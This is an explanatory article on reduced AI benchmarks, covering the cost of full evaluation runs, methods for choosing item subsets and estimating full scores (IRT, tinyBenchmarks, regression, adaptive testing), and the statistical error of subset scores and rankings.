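# Reduced AI benchmarks: what a smaller test loses, whether it is easier to game, and how much coverage to keep

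## What is a reduced benchmark, and why shrink a test at all?

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models. It consists of a fixed set of questions or tasks, a rule for marking the answers, and a score for comparing models. A reduced benchmark is a small part of the test that researchers run in place of the whole. They want it to give the same score, or at least the same ranking of models, for a fraction of the money.

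MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, is one example. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with four options each. Each question is an *item*, graded right or wrong separately from the rest. A model's score is the percentage of items it answers correctly, so 10,500 right answers out of 14,000 make 75%, and blind guessing makes about 25%. Ordering several models by score gives a ranking, which contains less information than the scores themselves. For example, models at 90, 75 and 60% rank in the same order as models at 76, 75 and 60%, although the leader is 15 points ahead in the first group and only 1 point ahead in the second.

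Evaluators often run several benchmarks together as a *suite* and average the results. One current suite is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0.1 combines nine benchmarks, the smallest with 40 physics problems and the largest with 3,000 factual questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 very hard exam questions, but each counts for 10% of the index. Solving one more terminal task therefore raises the index about as much as answering fifteen more exam questions correctly. A tester can shrink a suite by taking fewer items from each benchmark or by leaving out whole benchmarks, and the term "reduced benchmark" covers both.

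### What a full run costs

Concern about the cost of testing predates the current models. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) uses HELM as its test case, a suite from Stanford University with 16 core scenarios and about 65,000 examples. According to the paper, running one model through a suite of that kind costs more than $10,000 or takes more than 4,000 hours on graphics processors. For one model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the figure was about 4,200 hours, or 175 days on a single processor. The paper also notes that a developer who tests many saved copies of a model during training may spend more on testing than on training.

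By 2025 the main expense was testing reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reported that Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 on testing 12 reasoning models and around $2,400 on testing more than 80 non-reasoning models. That is more than $430 per reasoning model, compared with at most $30 for each of the others. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word, so longer working means a larger bill, and developers were also charging more per token for their newest models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, even as the price of a given level of performance kept falling.

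Agent tasks have made testing even more expensive. An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, reading files, running programs and checking the results, and each step uses tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged between 76 and 103 turns per task at its three highest effort levels, against 55 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. By June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had begun dividing the total cost and time of an index run by the number of tasks. The cost per task then ranged from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, and the time from 1.5 to 13.5 minutes. Two later models cost more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 and took 19.2 minutes per task at its maximum setting (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*), and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10.85 per task (Artificial Analysis,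 *Claude Fable 5.1*). Artificial Analysis has changed the make-up of the index since June, so some of the rise may come from harder tasks.

The Decoder reported that a complete run of the index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8. Published totals for Fable 5 differ by thousands of dollars, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. Even a plain question test is no longer cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) paid about $2,200, or roughly a dollar a question, to run Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, the parent of HLE-Diamond.

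Other evaluators report similar costs for testing agents. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agent results, is roughly $800 in fees. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and a pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a related test with images, costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Long research tasks cost even more. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), agents did AI research and development, and the mean cost per attempt at a task ranged from $3.90 for the cheapest model to $89.90 for the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each task three times, so one task cost about $270 for Opus 4.7.

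A company can afford a single run at these prices, but it strains a university group's budget. Developers also test again as they change the instructions, the surrounding software or the model, and *EarlyEval* puts a development cycle at dozens of such runs. Thirty runs at $400 each cost $12,000.

Shrinking a test would save the most on agent benchmarks, but these have the fewest items to cut. Six of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index have 132 items or fewer. While MMLU would still have 140 questions at a hundredth of its size, cutting Terminal-Bench 4.0 to just a fifth leaves 13 tasks, each worth nearly eight percentage points.

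### The problem, stated exactly

Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, surveyed 119 papers in a field that has grown quickly since 2024, and gave the problem one general form under the name benchmark compression. Someone first fixes the full evaluation: which items, under which conditions, and how the outcomes combine into a result. The reduced test then collects outcomes for only some of the items. A recovery rule turns those outcomes, together with any cheap extra information such as older models' results, into an estimate of the full result. The reduction succeeds if

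> difference between the estimated and the full result ≤ *ε*, while the cost of the reduced test < the cost of the full test

where *ε* (epsilon) is the largest error the user will accept.

A tester might pick 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items, at random or with the help of past results, and treat the percentage of right answers as an estimate of the full score. Suppose the tester accepts an error of up to two points. If a model gets 78 of the 100 right but would have scored 75% on the full test, the estimate is off by three points and the reduced test has failed for that model. The tester can't discover this without running the full test, so people who build reduced benchmarks check them on models whose full scores are already known.

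Such a drastic cut can work because items overlap. Past results form a *response matrix*, a table with one row per model and one column per item. If nearly every model that solves one item also solves another, and nearly every model that fails one also fails the other, the two columns are almost the same and the second adds little information. Ling and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 20% of the items gave results close to those of the full test on MMLU, on the arithmetic test GSM8K and on LongBench, a test with long documents. However, the overlap depends on the models tested as well as on the items, so newer models may solve one item and fail another even if older models always solved both or failed both.

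The effect of shrinking a benchmark depends on what is cut as well as how much. Perlitz and colleagues compared randomly drawn alternative versions of HELM. Choosing different scenarios would quite likely have changed the ranking and the winner, whereas choosing different examples within the scenarios made little difference to the overall ranking. They therefore advise against dropping whole datasets to save money, though this is a common practice.

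The definition leaves the user to specify which result the subset must preserve. Ling and colleagues stress that a subset can preserve the ranking without recovering the scores, and can identify the best model without ranking the rest correctly. It may also preserve the overall ranking but swap two models that are close together. A claim that a reduced benchmark "works" means little unless its makers say which of these results they tested.

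The score from a full run is also only an estimate. Agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so two full runs of the same agent can give different scores. This is one reason Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the terminal test, had each agent try its 89 tasks five times. Ling and colleagues therefore distinguish between reproducing one particular full run and estimating the average that many runs would approach. A reduced test that misses a single full run's score by one point may still match that average exactly.

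In their survey, Ling and colleagues add up the costs of building the subset, keeping it current and running it on each new model. Building it may cost almost nothing if public results exist. Otherwise, someone has to run a whole collection of older models through the full benchmark first, and the smaller test recovers that cost only after enough later use. Ling and colleagues therefore do not expect full runs to disappear. Full runs are still needed in formal reports for comparison with published leaderboards, and the savings come in development, screening and repeated checks.

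### Reduction and repair

Not every shorter test is a reduced benchmark in this sense. Sometimes the makers of a test delete bad questions, such as those a model can guess from the wording of the options or those that weak models get right and strong ones get wrong. Ling and colleagues call this benchmark repair. A repair is usually meant to change the score, whereas any change caused by a reduction is an error.

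Artificial Analysis, for example, uses a "hard subset" of CritPt v2, a physics test with 70 problems, in its index. It removed the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, because it wants a test on which strong models still differ. The subset score is not meant to estimate the full score, and it would be a poor estimate. A model that solves all 30 of the removed problems and 16 of the remaining 40 scores 66% on the full test but 40% on the subset. The subset doesn't save any work either, since the firm runs all 70 problems and then reports on the 40.

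The same firm cut its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected ambiguous questions, and wrote new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. HLE-Diamond also came from cleaning Humanity's Last Exam.

Some subsets fall between a reduction and a repair. Some researchers keep only the items that best separate models, report the score on those items directly, and check that the models stay in their original order. Such a subset is a reduction for ranking purposes, but its score is that of a new test. The distinction matters because a repaired benchmark needs its own evidence that it measures the right thing, and agreement with the old test can't provide it. Also, if a subset fails to reproduce the full score, its makers can't excuse the failure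 by calling the subset a repair afterwards.

### Three complaints

People may distrust reduced benchmarks for different reasons. Some object that the subset gives the wrong overall score or ranking. Others object that it hides weaknesses in particular subjects or languages. Some also suspect that a small test is easier to game.

The complaint about the overall score is the easiest to settle. A researcher takes models that weren't used to build the subset, compares their results on the reduced and full benchmarks, and reports the error. Old response matrices, which record how each model did on each question, are often enough for this.

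Those comparisons do not answer the complaint about hidden abilities, because errors in different subjects can cancel out in the average. The complaint is about *coverage*, the range of skills, subjects, languages and situations that a test samples often enough to support a conclusion about each. The full MMLU has about 250 questions per subject on average, but a 100-question subset has fewer than two. If a model's accuracy in one average-sized subject fell from 75% to 25%, its full MMLU score would fall by only 0.9 points, and a subset could track that score well while containing no questions from the subject. Answering the complaint requires separate results for each subject, each based on enough questions to be informative.

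Gaming a benchmark means raising a score without raising the ability the test is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. Overfitting is a form of gaming that comes from repeated use of the same items. A team keeps whatever changes improve its score on them, and the score rises without a matching rise on new items. Developers are tempted to chase scores because benchmark results can influence the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the turn to deep learning to a single result on the image test ImageNet in 2012. Even if scores on a subset and the full test agree perfectly in past results, that agreement can't show what happens once developers aim at the subset, because the developers of those past models were mostly not aiming at it, since it did not yet exist. To find out, someone has to optimize models for the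 subset and compare the gain there with the gain on new items.

A test can pass on one of these counts and fail on another. A fixed, public set of 100 MMLU items that closely predicts the full score would address the complaint about the overall score, but it would give almost no information about single subjects and would be easy to memorize. If a test instead used 57 secret questions, one from each subject, drawn anew for every model, memorizing earlier questions would help little, but chance alone would typically move the score of a model that averages 75% by nearly six points.

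A subset can also mislead about cost, which none of the three complaints covers. Medium-difficulty tasks are useful for ranking agents, because very easy and very hard tasks separate them poorly. But *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which studied how to choose software agents on a fixed budget, found that running only medium-difficulty tasks can underestimate the cost of running the full benchmark. A buyer who used a subset chosen for ranking to judge which agent is affordable could therefore be misled.

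Research on reduced benchmarks has covered gaming less than other risks. Ling and colleagues list the main risks of reduction as poor coverage, inaccurate estimates and delays from choosing items one after another. They do not list gaming, so most of the evidence about it has to come from work on overfitting, leaked test questions and cheating in full-size benchmarks.

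## How are the remaining items chosen, and how is the full score inferred?

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) treats choosing the items and estimating the full score as separate steps, so a tester can use one method to choose the items and another to estimate the score. Most methods are fitted on *source models*, older models with a recorded answer to every item, and then applied to *target models*, new models that will run only the subset.

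### Random and stratified sampling

The simplest method is to draw items at random and report the percentage that the model gets right. This needs no results from earlier models and assumes nothing about the new one, but the estimate is noisy. If the model's full score is *p*, as a fraction, the typical error from *n* random items is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a full score of 75%, that is 4.3 percentage points with 100 items and 2.2 with 400, so halving the error takes four times as many items.

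Stratified sampling removes part of this noise. The tester sorts the items into groups, usually by subject, and draws from every group, so the subset is less likely to contain mostly easy subjects by chance. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used a version in which the number of items from any two subjects differs by at most one. A 114-item subset of MMLU would then have two items from each of the 57 subjects. Because MMLU's subjects differ in size, the score on this subset estimates the unweighted average of the 57 subject scores. To estimate the percentage of all items answered correctly, the tester has to weight each subject's result by its share of the full benchmark's items.

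### Choosing items by their text

The first tester of a new benchmark may have only its questions to work from. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Coresets Before Score Sets*. A coreset is a small set that stands in for a large one. They joined each question with its reference answer, or with equivalent material such as the tests for a coding problem, and ran the text through an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so comparing two lists gives the similarity of two items, from 0 to 1.

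Yao and colleagues then looked for the subset *S* with the highest value of

> *f*(*S*) = the sum, over every item in the benchmark, of its similarity to the closest item in *S*

This is the facility location function, named after the problem of placing depots so that every customer has one nearby. Suppose three chemistry questions have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and a history question has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Picking one chemistry question gives a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.7. A second chemistry question would add only 0.2, while the history question would add 0.9, so the history question is picked next. Adding items one at a time like this always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value of *f*. This guarantee covers only the similarity of the texts, so it does not limit the error in a model's score.

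Yao and colleagues chose subsets of 70 to 200 items, or about two to six per benchmark, from 61,498 items across 35 benchmarks. Each chosen item could represent only items from its own benchmark. To estimate a model's overall score, they took the unweighted average of its scores on the chosen items in each benchmark, then averaged those results across the benchmarks.

The selection uses no past results, so it doesn't go out of date when better models appear. But Yao and colleagues used the scores of 12 models at a time to tune one setting, which controls how many neighbors each item keeps in the similarity table. Someone without any scores would have to reuse their value. The method also assumes that questions with similar text are similarly hard for a new model. This can fail when changing one number turns an easy problem into a hard one. It can also fail in the other direction, because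 items that look diverse may still test similar abilities, as Ling and colleagues point out.

### Grouping items by past answers

Past results show more directly which items behave alike. The small response matrix below covers four source models and six items, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
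| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17% |

Items 1 and 2 have identical columns, as do items 4 and 5. Item 3 differs from items 1 and 2 only for model D, while item 6 differs from every other item for at least two models. A clustering program set to form three groups would put items 1, 2 and 3 in one group, items 4 and 5 in another, and item 6 in a group by itself. The tester then keeps one typical item from each group, such as items 1, 4 and 6.

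Each kept item gets a weight equal to its cluster's share of the benchmark: 3/6 for item 1, 2/6 for item 4 and 1/6 for item 6. Model A solved items 1 and 4, so its estimate is 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6, or 83%, which matches its full score. The estimates for B and C also match their full scores. An unweighted average over the three items would give A, B and C the same score, two out of three. The weighted estimate can also be wrong. Model D failed all three kept items, so its estimate is zero, but it scored 17% on the full test because it solved item 3.

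Suppose a new model solves item 1 and fails items 4 and 6. Its estimated score is 50%, all from its answer to item 1. That estimate is right if the model would also have solved items 2 and 3. If it would have failed both, its full score is 17%, and the estimate is 33 points too high.

The method goes back to *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023), which dealt with classification tasks, where a model assigns a probability to each possible label. Vivek and colleagues compared the probabilities that the source models gave to the correct label, rather than whether their answers were right or wrong. Two items counted as close if these probabilities rose and fell together from model to model. They then chose anchor points so that every other item correlated strongly with at least one of them. A new model's score was the weighted average of its probabilities on the anchors. They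 designed this score to rank models, so it need not equal their accuracy. In a second version, they fitted a straight line from each anchor to every item in its cluster and used these lines to predict the model's probability on each item it had not run.

Anchor Points needs complete results from about ten or more source models, including their probabilities, which a plain record of right and wrong answers doesn't contain. It also assumes that correlations between items across the source models will hold for the new model. In their data, Vivek and colleagues found that patterns from the BERT family, an older type of language model, carried over poorly to other families. They recommend a varied set of source models but say they have no rigorous theory for choosing it.

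Maia Polo and colleagues adapted the method to a wider range of benchmarks by clustering on right and wrong answers, as in the example above. This version worked less well for specialized models, such as those for code, biology or finance, which have unusual patterns of strengths. The number of source models also matters. Four models allow only 16 different columns, so a benchmark of 14,000 items would average nearly 900 items per column, many of them alike only by chance. With hundreds of models, the columns become so long that the distances between them are less informative.

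### Item response theory

To get a more compact description of each item, Maia Polo and colleagues turned to item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. The version with two parameters gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination, *a*, and gives each test-taker an ability. The chance of a right answer is then

> P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

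Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If *a* = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. A larger *a* makes the chance rise more steeply around the item's difficulty, so the item better distinguishes models just below that level from those just above it. The Rasch model, a simpler version, sets *a* to 1 for every item.

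The formula also shows how much a single answer tells the tester about a model's ability. Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information:

> information = *a*² × P × (1 − P)

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 |

When a model solves a very easy item or fails a very hard one, the tester learns almost nothing, because the result was nearly certain beforehand. An item three units too easy or too hard for the model provides only 0.045 of information. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five items at the model's own level provide 25 × 0.25 = 6.25, for a standard error of 0.4 units. Reaching the same precision with items three units too easy would take nearly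 140 of them. The formula squares discrimination, so at the model's own level, an item with *a* = 2 provides as much information as four items with *a* = 1.

Software searches for the parameter values that make the recorded response matrix most probable. *tinyBenchmarks* gives each model several abilities, with the number chosen from 2, 5, 10 and 15, and gives each item a separate discrimination for each ability. A model can then be strong in one kind of task and weak in another.

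All of these numbers have to come from the source models, which are usually few. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers than human exams, far more items, and a less even spread of ability. Yao and colleagues ran into this problem with 18 models. They fitted an IRT-style model to different groups of them and compared which items came out as similar. The correlation between the fits ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, depending on the benchmark. At 0.30, the choice of items depends heavily on which models happened to be in the matrix. Some projects have much more data. The reduced benchmark metabench, for example, used the records of more than 5,000 language models, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026).

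### tinyBenchmarks: predicting the missing answers

Maia Polo and colleagues used IRT to choose items, clustering them by their fitted parameters and weighting each kept item by the size of its cluster, as before. To estimate the full score, they also used IRT to predict the new model's answers to the items it had not run.

To predict the full score, we first estimate the new model's ability from its answers on the subset. Suppose a test has six items, all with *a* = 1. The model answers three of them, gets two right, and has an estimated ability of 1. If the other three items have difficulties of −1, 0.5 and 2, its chances of solving them are 88%, 62% and 27%. Adding these expected successes to the two observed ones gives an estimated full score of (2 + 0.88 + 0.62 + 0.27) / 6, or 63%. Maia Polo and colleagues call this estimate performance-IRT (p-IRT).

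On MMLU, with 100 items out of 14,000, more than 99% of a p-IRT estimate consists of predictions. If the IRT model describes the new model badly, the estimate will be off, and running somewhat more items won't cure it. The cluster-weighted score has the opposite problem: it uses only real answers, but a small number of them makes it noisy. The main estimate in *tinyBenchmarks*, gp-IRT (generalized p-IRT), therefore mixes the two:

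> estimate = *λ* × weighted score + (1 − *λ*) × p-IRT estimate, where *λ* = *b*² / (*v* + *b*²)

Here *b* is the typical error of the IRT predictions, measured on held-out source models, and *v* is the variance of the weighted score. For a model near 75% with 100 chosen items, *v* is about 0.00047 under the researchers' default assumption that cluster-chosen items have half the random error of a random draw. If the IRT predictions are typically off by two points, *b*² = 0.0004 and *λ* = 0.46, so the real answers and the predictions count about equally. With 400 items, *λ* rises to 0.77.

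The method needs the full response matrix, and it assumes that the items that were easy or hard for earlier models will also be easy or hard for new ones. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that fails simple questions but solves complicated ones. They recommend updating the chosen items and the IRT parameters with data from newer models. They released a 100-item subset of each test, which made the method easy to adopt, and later papers regularly use gp-IRT as a baseline.

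### Regression from the subset to the full score

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. One method drew items at random and fitted a regression from the answers on those items to the full score. When the new models resembled the old ones, this method beat most of the methods that choose items carefully, including gp-IRT. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the choice of items matters much less than learning how the answers relate to the full score.

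In the example with six items, a regression would use the four source models to find the best weights for items 1, 4 and 6, plus a constant. The result is

> score = 2/12 + 5/12 × item 1 + 3/12 × item 4 + 1/12 × item 6

where each item counts as 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it didn't. This matches all four full scores, including that of model D, which the cluster weights missed. For the new model that solved only item 1, it gives 7/12, or 58%, instead of 50%.

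The perfect match is weak evidence, however, because the formula has four adjustable numbers and was fitted to only four models. Ridge regression, the usual remedy, penalizes large weights, which makes the fit on the source models slightly worse but predictions for new models steadier. The formula's errors on very strong and very weak models are harder to remove. It gives 92% to a model that solves every item and 17% to a model that solves none, because it was fitted only to models scoring between 17% and 83%. Bowyer and colleagues saw a milder form of this error in real data, where their regression tended to overrate the weakest models and underrate the strongest. They advise against using such subsets on models much better or worse than the source models.

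Their own method improves on both steps. It chooses items with an existing technique, minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). An item is relevant if knowing whether a model solved it helps a lot in predicting the model's full score, and redundant if it mostly repeats information from items already in the subset. The method adds one item at a time, taking the one with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. In the example matrix, once item 1 is in the subset, item 2 is completely redundant because its column is the same. Item 4 isn't redundant at all, because one of the two models that solved item 1 also solved item 4, as did one of the two that failed item 1.

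To estimate the full score, Bowyer and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, which can also give weight to pairs of items. For example, solving both item 1 and item 4 may be more informative about a model than the two successes taken separately. On benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, combining mRMR with this regression gave smaller errors and better rankings than the older methods when there were enough source models. With very few, gp-IRT had smaller errors because mRMR couldn't reliably identify the informative items. The new method was also much faster and more likely to pick the same items when the source models changed.

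Anchor Points and gp-IRT tend to keep items from across the whole range of difficulty, whereas mRMR concentrates on items of medium difficulty. Medium-difficulty items help to predict the total, but the subset no longer represents the benchmark, so its raw percentage is not a usable score. The older way of choosing items is still useful. When Bowyer and colleagues kept the items that Anchor Points chose and replaced only the weighted average with a regression, the results improved. On coding tests where a model gets several attempts at each problem, this hybrid was the best method for subsets of 10% and 15%.

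Regression can also work item by item. For a single new model, Zhang and colleagues predict each answer from the source models' answers to the same item. They then use the predictions to correct the score on a random sample:

> estimate = sample score + (1 − *n*/*N*) × (average prediction on items not run − average prediction on items run)

where *n* is the number of items in the sample and *N* the number in the full benchmark. Suppose a model solves 70% of 50 random MMLU items, and the predictions average 70% on those items but 74% on the rest. The draw was probably a little hard, and the estimate rises to about 74%. Zhang and colleagues adapted this from a statistical method called augmented inverse propensity weighting. It depends less on the new model resembling the old ones than the other regressions do, because as the sample grows the estimate approaches the true score even if the predictions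 are poor. It does require the sample to be random. *Learning More from Less* (2026) uses a similar regression for cases with few source models. It reduces each item's history to one number, the share of source models that solved it, since a regression on every model's separate answers would be unstable with so little data.

Most of these methods still need a response matrix without large gaps, but *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (November 2026) describes one that works from whatever stored responses are available, even if different models answered different questions. It uses embeddings of the responses to place the models in a shared space, and predicts their scores from their positions.

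### Adaptive testing

All the subsets described so far are the same for every new model, but the information table shows that the best item for a weak model can be nearly useless for a strong one. Adaptive testing, long used in human exams, chooses each item based on the answers so far. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), every model starts with the same item. After each answer, the program re-estimates the model's ability, calculates how much information each unused item would give at that ability, and runs the item that would give the most. The next item is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. The test ends when the model has answered a set number of items.

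The percentage of right answers on an adaptive test reveals little about a model's ability. The program keeps looking for items that the model has an even chance of solving, so weak and strong models may both get about half right. Hofmann and colleagues therefore report the ability estimate instead. To recover an ordinary score, a tester can use the p-IRT formula to predict all the missing answers from that estimate, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) does.

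Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on saved copies of six language models at different stages of training. They also tried it with randomly chosen items, to separate the effect of item selection from the effect of scoring by ability. Reporting ability instead of accuracy better predicted how models would rank on a different benchmark for the same skill. Choosing items adaptively made the score vary less from one saved copy to the next. It also reduced the number of mislabeled questions in a 100-item MMLU test from an average of 0.75 with random selection to 0.01. Mislabeled items tend to have low discrimination, so they carry little information and the adaptive test rarely picks them. The ability score isn't meant to equal the original percentage.

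Choosing each item based on the last answer relies more heavily on past data and means that items have to run one after another. Hofmann and colleagues fitted their IRT models to the results of 102 language models. The item difficulties they estimated have to hold for the new model too, and the method can't tell which of the items that none of the 102 models solved are harder. Ling and colleagues add that different models take different tests, which makes their results harder to compare directly and to reproduce.

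*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with graded scores instead of right and wrong answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies fixed and adaptive IRT tests to eight safety benchmarks, using answers from 192 models. Ling and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the new model first answers a small shared set of items. The program then finds the source models that answered most similarly, uses their results to build a subset suited to the new model, and gives the new model that whole subset at once.

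### Choosing a method for repeated use

In practice, much testing is of a single product that changes a little each week. She and Lin studied a data-analysis agent at Meta, where a full run of 519 questions takes about three hours. They had 574 past runs, and used the earlier half to build each method and the later half to check it. With so many runs of the same agent, they could also try the simpler method of reusing old results. If the agent had passed, or failed, a question in nearly all runs of the past week, they recorded that result without running the question again. This method assumes that an update won't change the results on those questions, so it can't detect an update that makes the agent fail one it usually passes. For the same amount of testing, it was less accurate than running a random sample of questions.

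Clustering by IRT parameters, the method behind *tinyBenchmarks*, also did poorly here, and did worse than random sampling once the subset reached 200 questions. She and Lin suggest two reasons. Versions of a single agent produce fewer distinct answer patterns than hundreds of different models, so the fitted parameters are less reliable. The subsets were also a large part of the benchmark, and a random draw of 200 of its 519 questions is already quite accurate.

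A cruder use of IRT worked better. She and Lin fitted the Rasch model, sorted the questions by difficulty, divided the list into equal slices and kept the middle question of each. This needs only a rough order of difficulty, which is easier to estimate from limited data than a full set of parameters. An adaptive test with several abilities gave the most accurate scores overall, but She and Lin deployed the fixed subset because it was simpler to operate. The questions in a fixed subset can run in parallel, whereas an adaptive test can't choose the next question until the agent finishes the current one.

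## How closely does a small subset reproduce the full score and ranking?

The error of a random subset can be calculated with simple arithmetic, so random sampling is the natural baseline. A more careful method of choosing items is worth the extra effort only if its error is smaller.

### The error of a single score

The previous section's formula for the typical error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), comes from the spread of single-item scores. Each item scores 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it doesn't, so the average over the benchmark is the full score, *p*. A random item is 1 − *p* above the average with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*. The average squared distance, or variance, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the typical error, or standard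 error.

The standard error of a random subset's score is largest when the full score is 50%. With 100 items it is then √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of random subsets score within 5 points of the full score and about 95% score within 10. Papers on reduced benchmarks usually report the mean absolute error instead, which is the average distance between the subset score and the full score. For bell-shaped errors, it is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 4 points here.

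A subset also uses up part of the benchmark, and this makes the estimate somewhat better than the formula suggests. For a benchmark of *N* items, the corrected standard error is

> √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1))

The finite-population correction reduces the standard error by less than half a percent for a sample of 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions. For 45 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, it cuts the error from 7.5 points to 5.3, and with all 89 tasks there is no sampling error. Even so, the number of items kept matters far more than the percentage. At a score of 50%, keeping a tenth of MMLU (1,400 questions) gives a standard error of 1.3 points, while keeping a tenth of Terminal-Bench 2.0 (nine tasks) gives a standard error of 16 points.

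The correction applies only if the tester wants the score on these tasks. To estimate how a model would do on new tasks of the same kind, the tester has to treat the full benchmark as a sample too, and then even a run of all 89 tasks has a standard error of 5.3 points.

### The error of a comparison

Often the tester only wants to know which of two models is better. If both models take the same items, the difference between their scores depends only on the items that one solves and the other fails.

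Suppose model A leads model B by *δ* on the full benchmark, and the two disagree on a fraction *q* of the items. On each item, A's result minus B's is 1, 0 or −1. The average of these differences is *δ* and the average of their squares is *q*, so their variance is *q* − *δ*². Over *n* random items from a large benchmark, the standard error of the measured lead is √((*q* − *δ*²)/*n*). To put A ahead in 80% of draws, the true lead has to be 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. Solving for *n* gives

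> *n* = 0.84² × (*q* − *δ*²)/*δ*²

If A leads B by 2 points and they disagree on 20% of items, A alone solves 11% of the items and B alone solves 9%. The formula gives 0.71 × 0.1996/0.0004, or about 350 items. The table shows the number for other cases.

| True lead | Models disagree on 10% of items | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 710 | 1,420 | 2,830 |
| 2 points | 180 | 350 | 710 |
| 5 points | 28 | 56 | 113 |

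If the lead is half as large, identifying the better model takes about four times as many items. Identifying it 95% of the time instead of 80% also takes nearly four times as many, or 1,350 items for the 2-point lead. If each model got its own random items, the number needed for 80% reliability would rise from 350 to nearly 900 for two models scoring near 50%, because an unusually easy set of items would raise only one model's score.

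### Which models a subset can tell apart

These figures are for random items. The methods in the previous section were designed to do better, and Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how much better they do. They grouped pairs of models by the gap between their full scores, in steps of half a point, and counted how often the subset ordered the pairs in each group the same way as the full benchmark. The smallest gap with at least 80% agreement is the subset's minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD). A subset with an MDAD of 10 can reliably order two models only if their full scores are at least 10 points apart. The 80% threshold is a convention from statistical power analysis, which is used to work out how large a sample must be to detect an effect.

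Yauney and colleagues used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of results for openly available models. The data covered 366 models on MMLU and more than 400 on each of three other tests: MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions; BIG-Bench Hard, with 5,761 problems from 24 difficult tasks; and GPQA, with 448 graduate-level science questions. They compared Anchor Points, the IRT clustering from *tinyBenchmarks*, a method that selects diverse items, and sampling stratified by the source models' confidence. They also tested random sampling, both from the whole benchmark and in equal numbers from each subject. Most results are averages over 50 trials, each with 300 source models, 50 target models and a new split of the items.

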